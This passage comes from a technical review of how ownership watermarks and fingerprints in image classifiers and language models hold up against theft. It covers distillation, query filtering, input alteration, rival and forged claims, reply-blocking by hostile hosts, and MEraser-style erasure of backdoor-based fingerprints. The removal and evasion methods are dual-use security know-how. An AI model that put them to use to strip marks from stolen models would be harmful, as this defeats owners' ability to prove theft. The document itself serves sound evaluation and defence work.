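A narrow response alone, however, is not enough to resist removal. ISSBA, a backdoor method that creates a different faint pattern for each picture, scored 0.037 on the same measure, almost the same as SEW, but Dehydration still reduced ISSBA's recall to 4.33%. *SEW* acknowledges that other features of a scheme also affect how well it resists removal.

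None of the six attacks used knowledge of SEW's design. The only test that did added noise to incoming pictures, which changes the owner's queries but not the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut recall from 100% to 15%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 92.97% to 62.56%, so a thief would gain nothing from it.

In an adaptive removal test, the attacker would know SEW's published procedure, including the patch size, but not the patch itself. The attacker could start with imitations of the kind Lee and colleagues made, or with WILD, because it makes the network ignore patches of random noise without having to find the right one. The evaluator should also run REFIT with both of its safeguards, since they are designed to preserve accuracy at learning rates that would otherwise damage the model.

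## Testing against copying, query filtering and rival claims

A watermark that survives every weight-editing attack can still fail against a thief who doesn't edit the weights. The thief can train a new model on the stolen model's answers, stop the owner's secret inputs from getting useful answers, or claim that the mark belongs to someone else.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker trains a new network on the marked model's answers. A weight watermark has almost no chance of carrying over, because the new weights have no connection to the old ones. The new network may not have a layer of the shape that the owner's key requires. A trigger-set mark can carry over, but only if the answers contain some information about it.

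The model's answers usually reveal very little about the watermark. In the toy model from the previous section, $w_2$ stored the owner's stamp. The copier's photographs have no stamp, so $x_2$ is 0 in all of them, and training never moves the copy's $w_2$ from its small random starting value. The copy learns $w_1 = 2$ from the answers, gives a stamped car a score of about $-2$, and labels it "car". Unlike a fine-tuning attacker, the copier has no strong $w_2$ to erase.

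*Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (2019) tested distillation as a removal attack, alongside pruning, rounding and fine-tuning. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested copying on ordinary neural networks and on classifiers that encode each input as a very long vector. On all four datasets, the copies stayed competitive at the task but matched the secret labels only at chance level. The owner's check failed for every copy, although some of the same marks had survived continued training of the original model.

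Lukas and colleagues found extraction more effective than editing the model or altering its inputs. The strongest form of extraction they tested was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a network someone else trained for a different task and fine-tunes it on the marked model's answers. They suggest this works because that network already has general low-level features, such as edge detectors, and doesn't need to relearn the ones that carry the mark. The entangled watermark, which its designers built to survive extraction, withstood copying into a new network of the same design. Copying into a network of a different design removed it on CIFAR-10, and transfer learning removed it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

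In the results table of Lukas and colleagues' paper, transfer learning removed every mark on CIFAR-10 except DAWN. In the text, they write in one place that it removed every mark and in another that only smooth retraining removed DAWN. DAWN gives wrong answers to a small share of each customer's queries and records them as the secret pairs, so a copier trains on the mark without knowing which answers are false. Smooth retraining sends several shifted or cropped versions of each picture and averages the answers, which mostly cancels the false ones. On ImageNet, the Noise scheme and BlackMarks survived transfer learning, and Lukas and colleagues had to combine attacks to remove every mark.

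Copying requires little computing power but a lot of data. The table gives figures for one processor rented at $0.43 an hour, the price at the time.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training an unmarked model from scratch | 1 hour | 100 hours, $43 |
| Transfer learning | About 40% of that time | 23 hours, about $10 |
| Unlabelled pictures needed to copy from scratch | About 20,000 | At least 500,000 |
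| Unlabelled pictures needed for transfer learning | About 5,000 | At least 500,000 |

The pictures used for copying have to resemble the owner's training data. When the copier used a large set of pictures from another source, almost every mark survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the researchers could not train an accurate copy. The costs also exclude any per-query fee, which a customer has to pay but a thief who has the model file does not.

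### The effect of the copier's pictures

Lee and colleagues found copying less effective than fine-tuning. Copies trained from scratch lost the watermark in 16 of 55 cases at a threshold of 10% recall and in 26 at 80%, compared with 19 and 36 for plain fine-tuning. Their attacker had half of the test set and added pictures from other datasets to the queries. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the copies lost too much accuracy to be useful. In the study by Lukas and colleagues, the attacker had all the training pictures, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results.

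The borrowed pictures may also have carried the mark into the copies. With IBM's unrelated-image scheme, recall in Lee and colleagues' copies was 99.76% on MNIST, 100% on GTSRB and 95.26% on CIFAR-10. Probably the marked model had learned to give the owner's chosen label to many kinds of irrelevant picture, and the copy learned to do the same from its answers. When Lukas and colleagues used real training pictures to copy models with this kind of mark, the mark disappeared on both datasets.

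An adaptive copier can add randomly labelled imitations of the secret inputs, as in adaptive fine-tuning. This lowered recall for unrelated images to 34.94% on MNIST and 9.02% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% on GTSRB. Evaluators who give the copier only unsuitable pictures will therefore overestimate how well some marks survive copying, so they should test a copier with real task data as well as one with substitutes.

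A copy can also recall secret labels for reasons other than the watermark. The entangled CIFAR-10 model of Lee and colleagues gave 15.54% of its secret labels, but its copy gave 52.02%. A copy is unlikely to inherit more of a watermark than the original had, so this one may have favoured the label that the secret inputs share. To check this, the evaluator can copy an unmarked model using the same pictures and measure that copy's recall on the same secret inputs.

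### Marks designed to survive copying

If ordinary queries don't reveal a mark, the designer can build the mark from things that ordinary queries do reveal. *T2S* (2026) argues that copies lose marks because the marked model processes secret and ordinary inputs with different neurons, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, reach the same diagnosis. Their scheme makes each secret input from four ordinary pictures:

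1. The owner groups the classes of the task by similarity into four clusters and picks a representative class from each. For CIFAR-10 these were airplane, cat, horse and truck.
2. The owner shrinks a picture from each class to a quarter of its size and tiles the four into one image.
3. All these collages get the label that an unmarked model is least likely to give them, which was "frog".
4. During training, an extra loss pulls the model's outputs for the collages towards its outputs for real frogs.
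5. The owner makes a trial copy of the finished model and keeps the 2,000 collages that work best on it, out of those that an unmarked model does not label "frog".

Anyone who copies the model's knowledge of airplanes, cats, horses and trucks also copies the features that the collages rely on.

Yang and colleagues count the mark as present when recall reaches 20%. In their main comparison, DeepTracer passed this threshold in all 18 combinations of dataset, copying method and type of answer. But only one of the 18 copies came within five percentage points of the marked model's accuracy. On ImageNet, the copies kept more than 99% recall but were too inaccurate to be useful to a thief, with 18% to 20% accuracy compared with 57% to 64% for the marked models.

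High recall in an inaccurate copy may not be evidence of a watermark. One CIFAR-10 copy had 16.69% accuracy and 97.15% recall. A model that answers "frog" to nearly everything would have about 10% accuracy and almost 100% recall, whether or not the model it copied had a watermark.

Further experiments provide better evidence, because most of the copies stayed useful. The marked model in these tests was 85.71% accurate on CIFAR-10.

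| Copier's network | Copier's pictures | Copy's accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the owner's | CIFAR-10 | 83.49% | 83.45% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 83.26% | 71.45% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 82.08% | 58.50% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 81.16% | 51.65% |
| DenseNet161 | CIFAR-10 | 83.30% | 42.30% |
| Same as the owner's | TinyImageNet | 81.37% | 99.85% |
| DenseNet161 | TinyImageNet | 78.98% | 99.70% |

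The mark survived in every copy. Yang and colleagues tested the secret inputs on unmarked models and on models with similar marks. None exceeded 8% recall, so a recall of 42.30% is strong evidence of copying. But recall was much lower when the copier had real CIFAR-10 pictures, especially with a different network. Testing with TinyImageNet pictures alone would have made the mark seem almost impossible to lose.

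The paper also reports that DeepTracer withstands "transfer learning", which Yang and colleagues tested by fine-tuning a marked model for a new task. The attack that Lukas and colleagues found so effective instead starts from somebody else's network and trains it on the marked model's answers. Evaluators should run that attack on any scheme meant to survive copying.

A customer who copies a model has the copy's file and can edit it like any other thief. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) criticises designers for not testing removal after copying, and proposes an attack on entangled marks in copied models and a mark meant to resist it. *T2S* also claims that its mark survives removal attempts after copying. Yang and colleagues tested copying followed by removal, with an attacker who knows about the collages, makes some with random labels, and fine-tunes the copy on them. Recall stayed above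 40% when the attacker guessed the classes and fell to 27.10% when the attacker knew them. Both results pass the 20% threshold, but the second does so by only 7.1 percentage points. Keeping the classes secret also gives little protection, since there are only 210 ways to choose four classes from ten.

### Spotting the owner's queries

A thief who offers a stolen model as a query service controls which inputs reach the model. If the service can recognise the owner's secret inputs, it can answer them at random without changing the model.

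Lee and colleagues built such a filter by training one autoencoder per class to reconstruct ordinary pictures. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of picture well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the filter flags any input that differs too much from its reconstruction. When half the inputs were secret and half ordinary, the filter classified at least 85% of them correctly for 38 of the 55 marked models.

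Whether that is good enough for a thief depends on which inputs the filter gets wrong. Let $d$ be the share of secret inputs it catches and $e$ the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. On an even mix, its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{d + (1 - e)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d - e = 2A - 1.$$

At 85% accuracy, $d - e$ is 0.70. The filter might catch 70% of the secret inputs without flagging any customers' pictures, which would leave a CIFAR-10 owner with about 37% recall. Or it might catch all the secret inputs but give random answers to 30% of customers' pictures, which would ruin the service.

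A filter that is 97.5% accurate must catch at least 95% of secret inputs and can flag at most 5% of ordinary ones, so it lowers the service's accuracy by less than five percentage points. Lee and colleagues' filter reached this level for 17 of the 38 models, all trained on MNIST, GTSRB or CIFAR-10. For the other 21, the published figure does not show whether a thief could use the filter without losing too much accuracy.

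For unrelated images on TinyImageNet, the filter was right only 39.40% of the time, so it must have flagged at least 21% of ordinary pictures. Lee and colleagues had set the filter to flag at most 0.1% of the pictures used to train the autoencoders, but with about 25 training pictures per class, that limit did not hold for new pictures. An evaluator should therefore measure $d$ and $e$ separately on pictures the filter has never seen.

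Only the exponential-weighting scheme largely escaped detection, because its secret inputs are unaltered photographs from the task. The filter reached 85% on just one of the scheme's five models, at 85.50%.

DeepTracer's collages also did well against filters. Two standard methods for finding unusual data caught at most 37.12% of them, but neither was designed to find collages. A thief who has read the paper could train a small classifier to recognise four pictures joined in a grid, which looks easy. Yang and colleagues tested attackers who use their knowledge of the collages to fine-tune the model, but didn't test any who use it to filter queries.

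### Altering every input

The service can also alter every incoming picture slightly, without trying to identify which ones are the owner's. Shrinking, shifting or blurring a picture of a car leaves the car recognisable to a person or a good model, but may disrupt a printed word or a precise pattern of noise.

*Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (2020) describes an attack that alters pictures with a combination of rescaling, a faint random pattern and spatial distortion. It tests the attack on secret inputs that use small perturbations, patches, printed content or unrelated images. In a second stage, the thief fine-tunes the model for ten epochs on altered pictures. This weakens the mark further and improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, which the alterations would otherwise reduce.

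Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, call input alteration the biggest threat to watermarks, because it usually requires no training data and no knowledge of the scheme or the model. But Lukas and colleagues tried seven simpler alterations, including blurring, noise and JPEG compression, and found that they often lowered recall but seldom removed a mark. Blurring and reconstruction worked against Adi's scheme and the Noise scheme on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues did not test the combination from *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, so stronger alterations might still remove marks that survived their tests.

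Wang and colleagues designed their own mark to resist altered inputs. They train a small separate network to respond to secret picture backgrounds and add its output to the main model's. Because the main model is not trained on the mark, its accuracy hardly changes. For the same reason, a thief who has the model file could delete the small network and keep the main one, so resistance to altered inputs is little evidence that the mark would survive weight editing.

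An evaluator should apply alterations to both secret and ordinary inputs, and report recall and accuracy together at several strengths. DeepTracer's lowest recall under blurring, noise and coarser pixel values was 64.15%. Heavy cropping reduced recall to below 20%, but also ruined the model's performance on ordinary pictures.

### Claiming the model with a rival mark

A thief can present their own watermark instead of hiding the owner's. In an ownership piracy attack, the thief trains extra secret pairs into the stolen model. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the model unchanged and constructs inputs that look like secret pairs. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model labels photographs of apples "airplane" after alterations too slight for a person to notice. The thief can present these altered photographs as an unrelated-image watermark.

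Lee and colleagues argue that neither attack works by itself, because a judge can ask both sides for an unmarked model that performs equally well. The owner has one from before the marking, while the thief, who stole the model afterwards, has only marked versions. Disputes over images use a similar test, in which each side has to produce the unmarked original.

This test has two weaknesses even against a thief who cannot remove marks. Many owners embed the mark while training from scratch, so they have no earlier version and would have to train a second model. The judge can also confirm only that a model doesn't respond to the secret inputs the two sides have disclosed, not that it has no marks.

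The test fails completely against a thief who removes the owner's mark before adding another. The thief keeps the cleaned model, adds a rival mark to a second copy, and runs the service on that copy. When the judge asks for an unmarked model, the thief hands over the cleaned one. Lee and colleagues reply that such a thief would use the cleaned model and no dispute would arise. That is probably true of a thief who wants to avoid attention, but not of one who wants to license the model to others or accuse the owner of copying.

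They recommend testing this sequence, and they tested it by copying each model and then adding a rival mark. In 24 of the 55 cases, the copy stayed accurate and the thief's recall exceeded the owner's by at least 20 percentage points. In 21, the gap was at least 60 points. Constructing inputs for the copies, without training them further, produced a gap of at least 20 points in 23 cases.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepTracer against a thief who mixed a rival mark into the data used for copying. They report that it resists rival claims, because the thief's mark had a recall of 11.16% or less in the final copies while the owner's stayed above 95%. In Lee and colleagues' test, the thief added the rival mark after copying and usually reached more than 85% recall. The DeepTracer result may therefore reflect a poor way of adding a mark, although it does show that the owner's mark was still readable.

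### Dated commitments and forged claims

A dated commitment handles simple piracy better than a request for an unmarked model. If the owner commits to the secret pairs before releasing the model, as Adi and colleagues proposed, a thief's commitment will carry a later date.

However, dates don't protect an innocent company from a dishonest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes an accuser who prepares altered pictures with wrong labels, fine-tunes their own model on them, and commits to the model and the pictures. Alterations that fool one network often fool others, so an independent model that a company releases later may give the accuser's labels, and the accuser will have the earlier date. Asking for an unmarked model wouldn't expose the fraud either, since the accuser can train one honestly.

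Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, prevent this kind of forgery by not letting anyone choose the secret inputs freely. The owner picks a secret seed $K$ and applies a one-way function $F$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i).$$

Each $B_i$ is a secret input that looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written in a base equal to the number of classes in the task. An accuser can adjust a picture until a model gives the label they want, but the picture then won't fit the chain, so they can only try new seeds and hope the labels match.

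How hard it is to make a false ownership claim depends on the decision threshold. Choi and colleagues fed 10 million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 model, which put 99.62% of them in one class and none in five others. They calculate that a random chain would match 14 or more of 100 labels about twice in a trillion tries, and they accept 14 matches as proof. The calculation assumes that the most common class appears exactly ten times in the signature, but in about one random signature in eight it appears at least 14 times. An accuser with such a signature would match about 14 labels with almost any seed, because the model gives nearly all random inputs the same label.

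Accusers who can generate new signatures at will would need only a handful of attempts to find one that passes by chance. Requiring 30 matches would reduce each signature's chance of passing to less than one in a million. The judge should also calculate the threshold from the signature's actual digits, and make each side register its signature before seeing the model.

The low threshold also makes the scheme's removal results harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues report that the mark survived copying into a new network trained from scratch, although Lukas and colleagues removed Adi's abstract-image mark this way. At the 1% false-alarm rate used in the ChainMarks tests, 12 matches out of 100 are enough to pass on CIFAR-10. About three in ten random signatures contain the favoured class at least 12 times, so an unmarked copy could pass. Comparing the number of matches in each copy with the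 number in an unmarked model would show whether the mark survived.

Transfer learning removed the ChainMarks watermark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not stop transfer learning or distillation, and say its main contribution is preventing forged claims. ChainMarks could therefore make a surviving mark more convincing in court, but it doesn't help an owner whose mark has disappeared from the copy.

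### Which attacks count as removal

As set out earlier, copying a model counts as removing its watermark if the surrogate model stays accurate and the owner's watermark reading falls below the threshold. This holds even though the attacker has built a new model and left the original unchanged. Query filtering does not remove the watermark, and a rival claim does so only if the attacker also makes the owner's watermark unreadable.

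| Attack | What to measure | Does it remove the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accuracy and recall of the copy, with different pictures, answers and starting networks | Yes, if the copy meets both conditions |
| Spotting secret queries | Share of secret inputs caught and of ordinary inputs flagged | No, the model still has it |
| Altering all inputs | Recall and accuracy at each strength | No, unless the attacker also retrains the model |
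| Adding a rival mark | Recall of both marks | Only if the owner's becomes unreadable |
| Constructing secret inputs | How often forged claims succeed against stolen and independent models | No |

These attacks need separate scores because the owner can respond to them differently. If a court orders the thief to hand over the model file, an expert can query the model directly, without any filter. If the thief adds a rival mark after the theft, a dated commitment can show that the owner's mark came first. Neither response helps against an accurate copy that lacks the mark.

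A combined score hides these differences. Lee and colleagues count how many of nine attacks, including the adaptive versions, succeed on each dataset. Exponential weighting and the entangled mark score the same by this measure, with six attacks succeeding on each scheme's worst dataset. But copies of the exponential-weighting models kept at most 4% watermark recall, while copies of the entangled MNIST model kept more than 96%. The filter identified 98.55% of inputs correctly for the entangled MNIST model and only 62.50% for the exponential-weighting one. An owner worried about customers copying a service would therefore choose differently from one who expects a thief to filter queries.

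## Testing ownership marks in language models

Ownership marks in large language models have been tested in the same sequence as those in image classifiers, several years later. Designers first checked whether their marks survived fine-tuning, quantisation and similar changes. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) observed that such tests had "mostly focused on benign perturbations". They attacked ten recent schemes as a thief who runs the stolen model as a service could.

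A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Whoever hosts a stolen model controls this software and can change the replies without changing the model's weights.

Nasery and colleagues mention two real cases. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew it in 2024 after outsiders used queries to show that it derived from another team's model. That year, an anonymous user also published miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately for early access.

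### Marks that identify a model and marks in its text

Most ownership marks for language models are trigger-set watermarks, which pair secret prompts with fixed replies. Researchers usually call them fingerprints, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEraser* that they are essentially the backdoor watermarks that IBM's researchers described in 2018. Instructional Fingerprinting, an early example, trains the model to give a set answer when asked to decrypt a meaningless message. Chain&Hash pairs unusual but natural questions with randomly chosen words.

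*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) embeds a watermark in the model's weights. It assumes an attacker who knows something about the algorithm but not the key, and reports that the watermark survives reordering and rescaling of the weights as well as fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation.

A text mark has a different purpose, which is to show that a passage came from a particular model. The best-known kind, the red-green mark, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by $\delta$, which multiplies their odds against red ones by $e^\delta$. If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and $N_G$ of a passage's $L$ tokens are green, the detector computes

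$$z = \frac{N_G - \gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens contains about 50 green tokens. A count of 80 gives a $z$ of 4.9, and a count at least that high occurs by chance only two or three times in a million.

The sampling software normally adds this mark, so a thief who has the weights can generate text without it. Developers who publish their weights can instead train the model to imitate the marked probabilities, so that the weights produce marked text without that software.

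### Survival under ordinary changes

*LeafBench*, a benchmark described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), contains 149 models and covers 13 techniques applied after a model's initial development. Several matter more for language models than for image classifiers:

- **Instruction tuning** trains a model on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text.
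- **Low-rank adapters** (LoRA) leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, which makes fine-tuning cheap.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, for instance by averaging them, without further training.
- **System prompts** are instructions that the host places ahead of every user's message.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested five text marks under most of these operations. They embedded each mark in Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights, then changed the model and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which they detected the mark, at a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. GaussMark, one of the five, adds secret random noise to the weights of one layer.

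| Change to the model | Red-green mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantising to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights (WANDA) | 100% | 97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Adapter, 500 steps on web text | 76% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, 500 steps on web text | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps on web text | 22% | 29% |
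| Full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps on maths problems | 55% | 66% |

Quantisation and pruning barely affect the marks, because both methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same. Fine-tuning on web text damages the marks most, with no visible harm to the writing. Gloaguen and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, a second language model's uncertainty about each token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens. With the red-green mark, perplexity fell from 6.6 to 5.5 after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, and a drop normally indicates more fluent text.

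The fine-tuning test is severe for the red-green mark, because the researchers fine-tuned on the same web collection they had used to teach it. The adapter test is mild for GaussMark, because the adapters modified only attention layers and the mark was in another kind of layer. The maths result overstates how well both marks survive, because it comes from general text. None of the marks held up when the researchers examined answers to maths questions, which are what a customer would want from a maths model.

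*OpenStamp* (2026) proposes a newer text mark for open weights. It also fine-tunes models on web text, but presents this as an adversary's attempt to erase the mark, while it treats instruction tuning and quantisation as things users commonly do. A reader comparing the two papers could easily count fine-tuning on web text as a robustness test in one and a security test in the other.

### Merging

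If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the marked ones, a simple merge gives

$$\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_M - \theta_0 = \alpha(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Merging the marked model equally with the unmarked original halves every change that the owner made to embed the mark. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, point out that few users would do this, because they start from the released model and may never see the original. They more often merge two fine-tuned versions of the marked model, such as one for German and one for maths. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 public merged models.

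Scharff and colleagues therefore tested several such combinations, including merges of merges. In 93% of the settings they compared, merging with the unmarked original did more damage than a realistic series of merges with the same final share of marked weights. The simpler test is thus a useful substitute, though it tends to overstate the damage slightly.

They also trained a mark to survive merging. At each training step, they temporarily merge the model with the unmarked original in a random proportion and adjust the weights so that the merged version produces marked text. With one merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper calls the procedure adversarial training, but it simulates only merging, which ordinary users do, so the gain is in robustness to ordinary use rather than in resistance to deliberate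 removal.

Published results conflict on how well secret prompts survive ordinary changes to a model. The table compares three studies that tested the same two schemes: Zhang and colleagues; *DNF* (2026); and *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The percentages are trigger-set recall after the change.

| Study | Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain&Hash |
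|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| *DNF* | Fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equal merge, Llama-2 | 0% | 80% |
| *DNF* | Equal merge, Mistral | Survives | Mostly gone |

The two studies reached opposite results on whether Instructional Fingerprinting survives merging. *DNF* attributes its durability to its rare tokens, which have little to do with the model's normal behaviour, but that cannot explain why the mark disappeared in the other study. The studies used different models and merging partners, and either difference may matter more than the scheme. Fu and colleagues found one mark that vanished when the models were merged in equal proportions but survived completely at the neighbouring proportions. Evaluators should therefore test several partners and proportions before ranking schemes.

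A system prompt alone can hide a mark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that adding English instructions reduced one older scheme's recall to zero on two models but left it at 100% on a third.

### A hostile host

Nasery and colleagues assume a thief who has the weights, can change them freely, and knows the marking procedure but not the owner's random choices. The owner can only query the thief's model. They also assume the thief has no other model of equal quality, since someone who did would have little reason to steal.

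Seven of the ten schemes check for a reply that the model has memorised, and memorisation gives that reply an unusually high probability. For example, if a secret question should produce the word "saffron", the model may give "saffron" a probability of 0.99, followed by variants such as "Saffron". The host's software blocks the most likely token and its variants for the first few steps, so the model writes something else. Blocking every high-probability answer would ruin replies to easy factual questions, so the software intervenes only above a chosen level of certainty.

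An owner can respond by accepting the secret word anywhere in the reply. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker therefore generates several trial replies first, looks for a word that keeps appearing with high probability, and makes that word less likely throughout the opening of the final reply.

Other schemes use strings of mixed scripts and broken words that a program has optimised to trigger the reply. These strings look nothing like a customer's question, and a small language model assigns them extremely high perplexity. The host can therefore refuse any prompt above a perplexity limit, much as a thief can filter out unusual pictures sent to an image classifier.

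The table covers the eight schemes that embed a mark. Usefulness is the model's average score on four benchmarks (instruction following, school maths, expert science questions and factual recall), relative to the same model's score without the attack.

| Scheme | Host's method | Secret prompts that failed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Blocking the reply | 100% | Under 5% |
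| Chain&Hash | Blocking the reply | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Blocking the reply | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | Blocking the reply | 100% | About 5% |
| FPEdit | Blocking the reply | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Blocking after trial replies | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Almost none |
| MergePrint | Refusing odd prompts | 100% | Almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | Learning the green tokens | 65% | 8% |

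The remaining two schemes add nothing to the model. They search for prompts to which it already responds unusually, and refusing odd prompts defeated both.

FPEdit shows the gap between robustness and security. *FPEdit* (2025) reports average recall of 98.25% after full fine-tuning and 99.58% after fine-tuning with adapters. Yet the host stopped about 90% of FPEdit's secret prompts from working without any training.

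The domain-specific watermark is a red-green text mark that a model is trained to produce on one subject, here healthcare, so that the model can be identified. Nasery and colleagues found that the mark leaked into other subjects, where it appeared in about 35% of generated texts. They compared the marked model's probabilities with another model's to work out which tokens the marked model favoured, then lowered their scores.

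### When failed prompts do not defeat the owner

These percentages are for individual prompts, but an owner judges a model on its replies to the whole set. Chain&Hash used 128 secret prompts, so a 95% failure rate leaves about six correct replies. If an unmarked model had a one in a thousand chance of producing each secret word, it would match six or more in fewer than one in 100 million runs of the full set. An owner with a sensible decision threshold would therefore still recognise the marked model.

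The 65% figure for the domain-specific watermark falls even further short of removal. The other 35% of replies still passed a test that only 1% of unmarked replies should pass. The owner can also pool replies, because $z$ grows with the square root of the amount of text. After the attack, the typical reply had a $z$ of about 1.6, but ten such replies of equal length give a combined $z$ of about 5.2, which unmarked text reaches about once in ten million tries. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would strengthen the owner's case, but warn that the host might then notice the subject of the queries and block it.

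None of these attacks erases the mark from the weights, so an expert who has the model file can still find it, as with query filtering. But blocking does protect a thief when the owner can reach the model only through the thief's service, and designers made most of these marks for that situation.

### Erasing the mark from the weights

MEraser, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, changes the model itself. The attacker, who knows neither the secret prompts nor their replies, fine-tunes the model on 300 ordinary conversations with the answers shuffled so that none fits its question. This breaks memorised links between prompts and replies but also harms the model, so the attacker fine-tunes it again on 600 proper conversations.

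The researchers tested three schemes on three models, each with about seven billion weights. Recall fell from 100% to 0% in all nine combinations. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations had left recall for Instructional Fingerprinting at 100%.

The attack, which Zhang and colleagues call harmless, lowered accuracy on standard tests only slightly. But for models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity after the repair was 52% to 114% higher than before the attack, with the largest increase on AmberChat, from 4.26 to 9.10. For the other two schemes perplexity fell, perhaps because embedding the mark had already damaged the model. The attack is therefore convincing against those two schemes, but how much it harms models marked with Instructional Fingerprinting is uncertain.

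Fu and colleagues object that MEraser needs different training settings for each scheme, and a thief who doesn't know the scheme cannot easily choose them. Their own attacks don't change the weights. Instead, they combine three models to produce each answer, assuming that each model carries a different mark. At each step, every model lists its 20 most likely tokens, and the software normally keeps only tokens that at least two models list, which filters out a secret reply that only one model has been trained to give.

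The first version of the attack suppressed every secret reply in tests of three schemes on six models. A second version, in which the models vote on complete replies, suppressed 78% to 100% of them on average. Accuracy on six benchmarks mostly stayed level or improved.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the two helpers were capable models themselves, in some cases newer than the stolen one. Nasery and colleagues had good reason to exclude this kind of attacker. An evaluator should also score the two helpers without the stolen model. If they do just as well, the thief has hidden the theft but gained nothing from it, and still pays to run three models for every reply.

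### Measuring harm to free-form text

Unlike an image classifier's label, a language model's reply can be correct but badly written, so an attack may do damage that a multiple-choice test cannot detect. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, found such damage when they re-examined a mark that appears only in French text.

| Measure | Unmarked model | Marked model |
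|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on French benchmarks | 64% | 61% |
| Perplexity on French stories (lower is better) | 4.63 | 28.27 |
| Story quality, scored by another language model | 7.76 | 3.73 |

The earlier evaluation reported little harm. According to Hwang and colleagues, it relied on accuracy and on a figure labelled perplexity that actually measured the average spread of the model's predictions. The owner's mark caused the harm here, but an attack can cause the same kind of harm.

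The four benchmarks used by Nasery and colleagues cover different abilities, but none tests open-ended prose. The attacks that block memorised replies alter fewer than 16 tokens, all at the start of the reply. A model can recover from an odd opening in a long solution to a maths problem, but not in a one-word answer. An average over both can hide a large loss on short answers, so evaluators should report each benchmark separately and add a test of longer writing. Perplexity alone is not enough because it can miss repetitive text, as Scharff and colleagues note.

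### Designers' replies

Some designers now test their marks against attackers who try to remove them. *iSeal* (2025) assumes that the thief fully controls the suspect model, and keeps part of the secret outside that model. The paper reports 100% recall in settings where the recall of earlier methods fell to zero. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the general design and can rewrite replies before the owner receives them. *VertMark* (2026) includes an attacker who fully knows its core mechanism.

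*PathMark* (2026) marks mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks (experts). The mark's recall was still 99% after an attacker had spent ten epochs embedding a second mark. The paper also tests deleting rarely used experts and making the model unlearn random imitations of the secret prompts. Unlearning the imitations lowered recall slightly but raised perplexity sharply, so an attacker would ruin the model before removing the mark this way.

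An attack's success can depend on how much the attacker knows. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) identifies models by their existing preferences between pairs of words, without embedding anything. An attacker who had the secret pairs escaped detection completely. An attacker who knew the method and its settings but not the pairs, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, did much worse, and one who knew only the general idea almost always failed.

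Secret prompts can also leak during a dispute, when the owner has to show them to somebody. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tests this by giving the attacker half of the prompts. Training an adapter on the disclosed prompts eventually reduced their recall to zero, but the undisclosed prompts kept some of their effect, especially when the designer had spread the signal over more variants. An owner who expects several disputes should therefore keep some prompts undisclosed.

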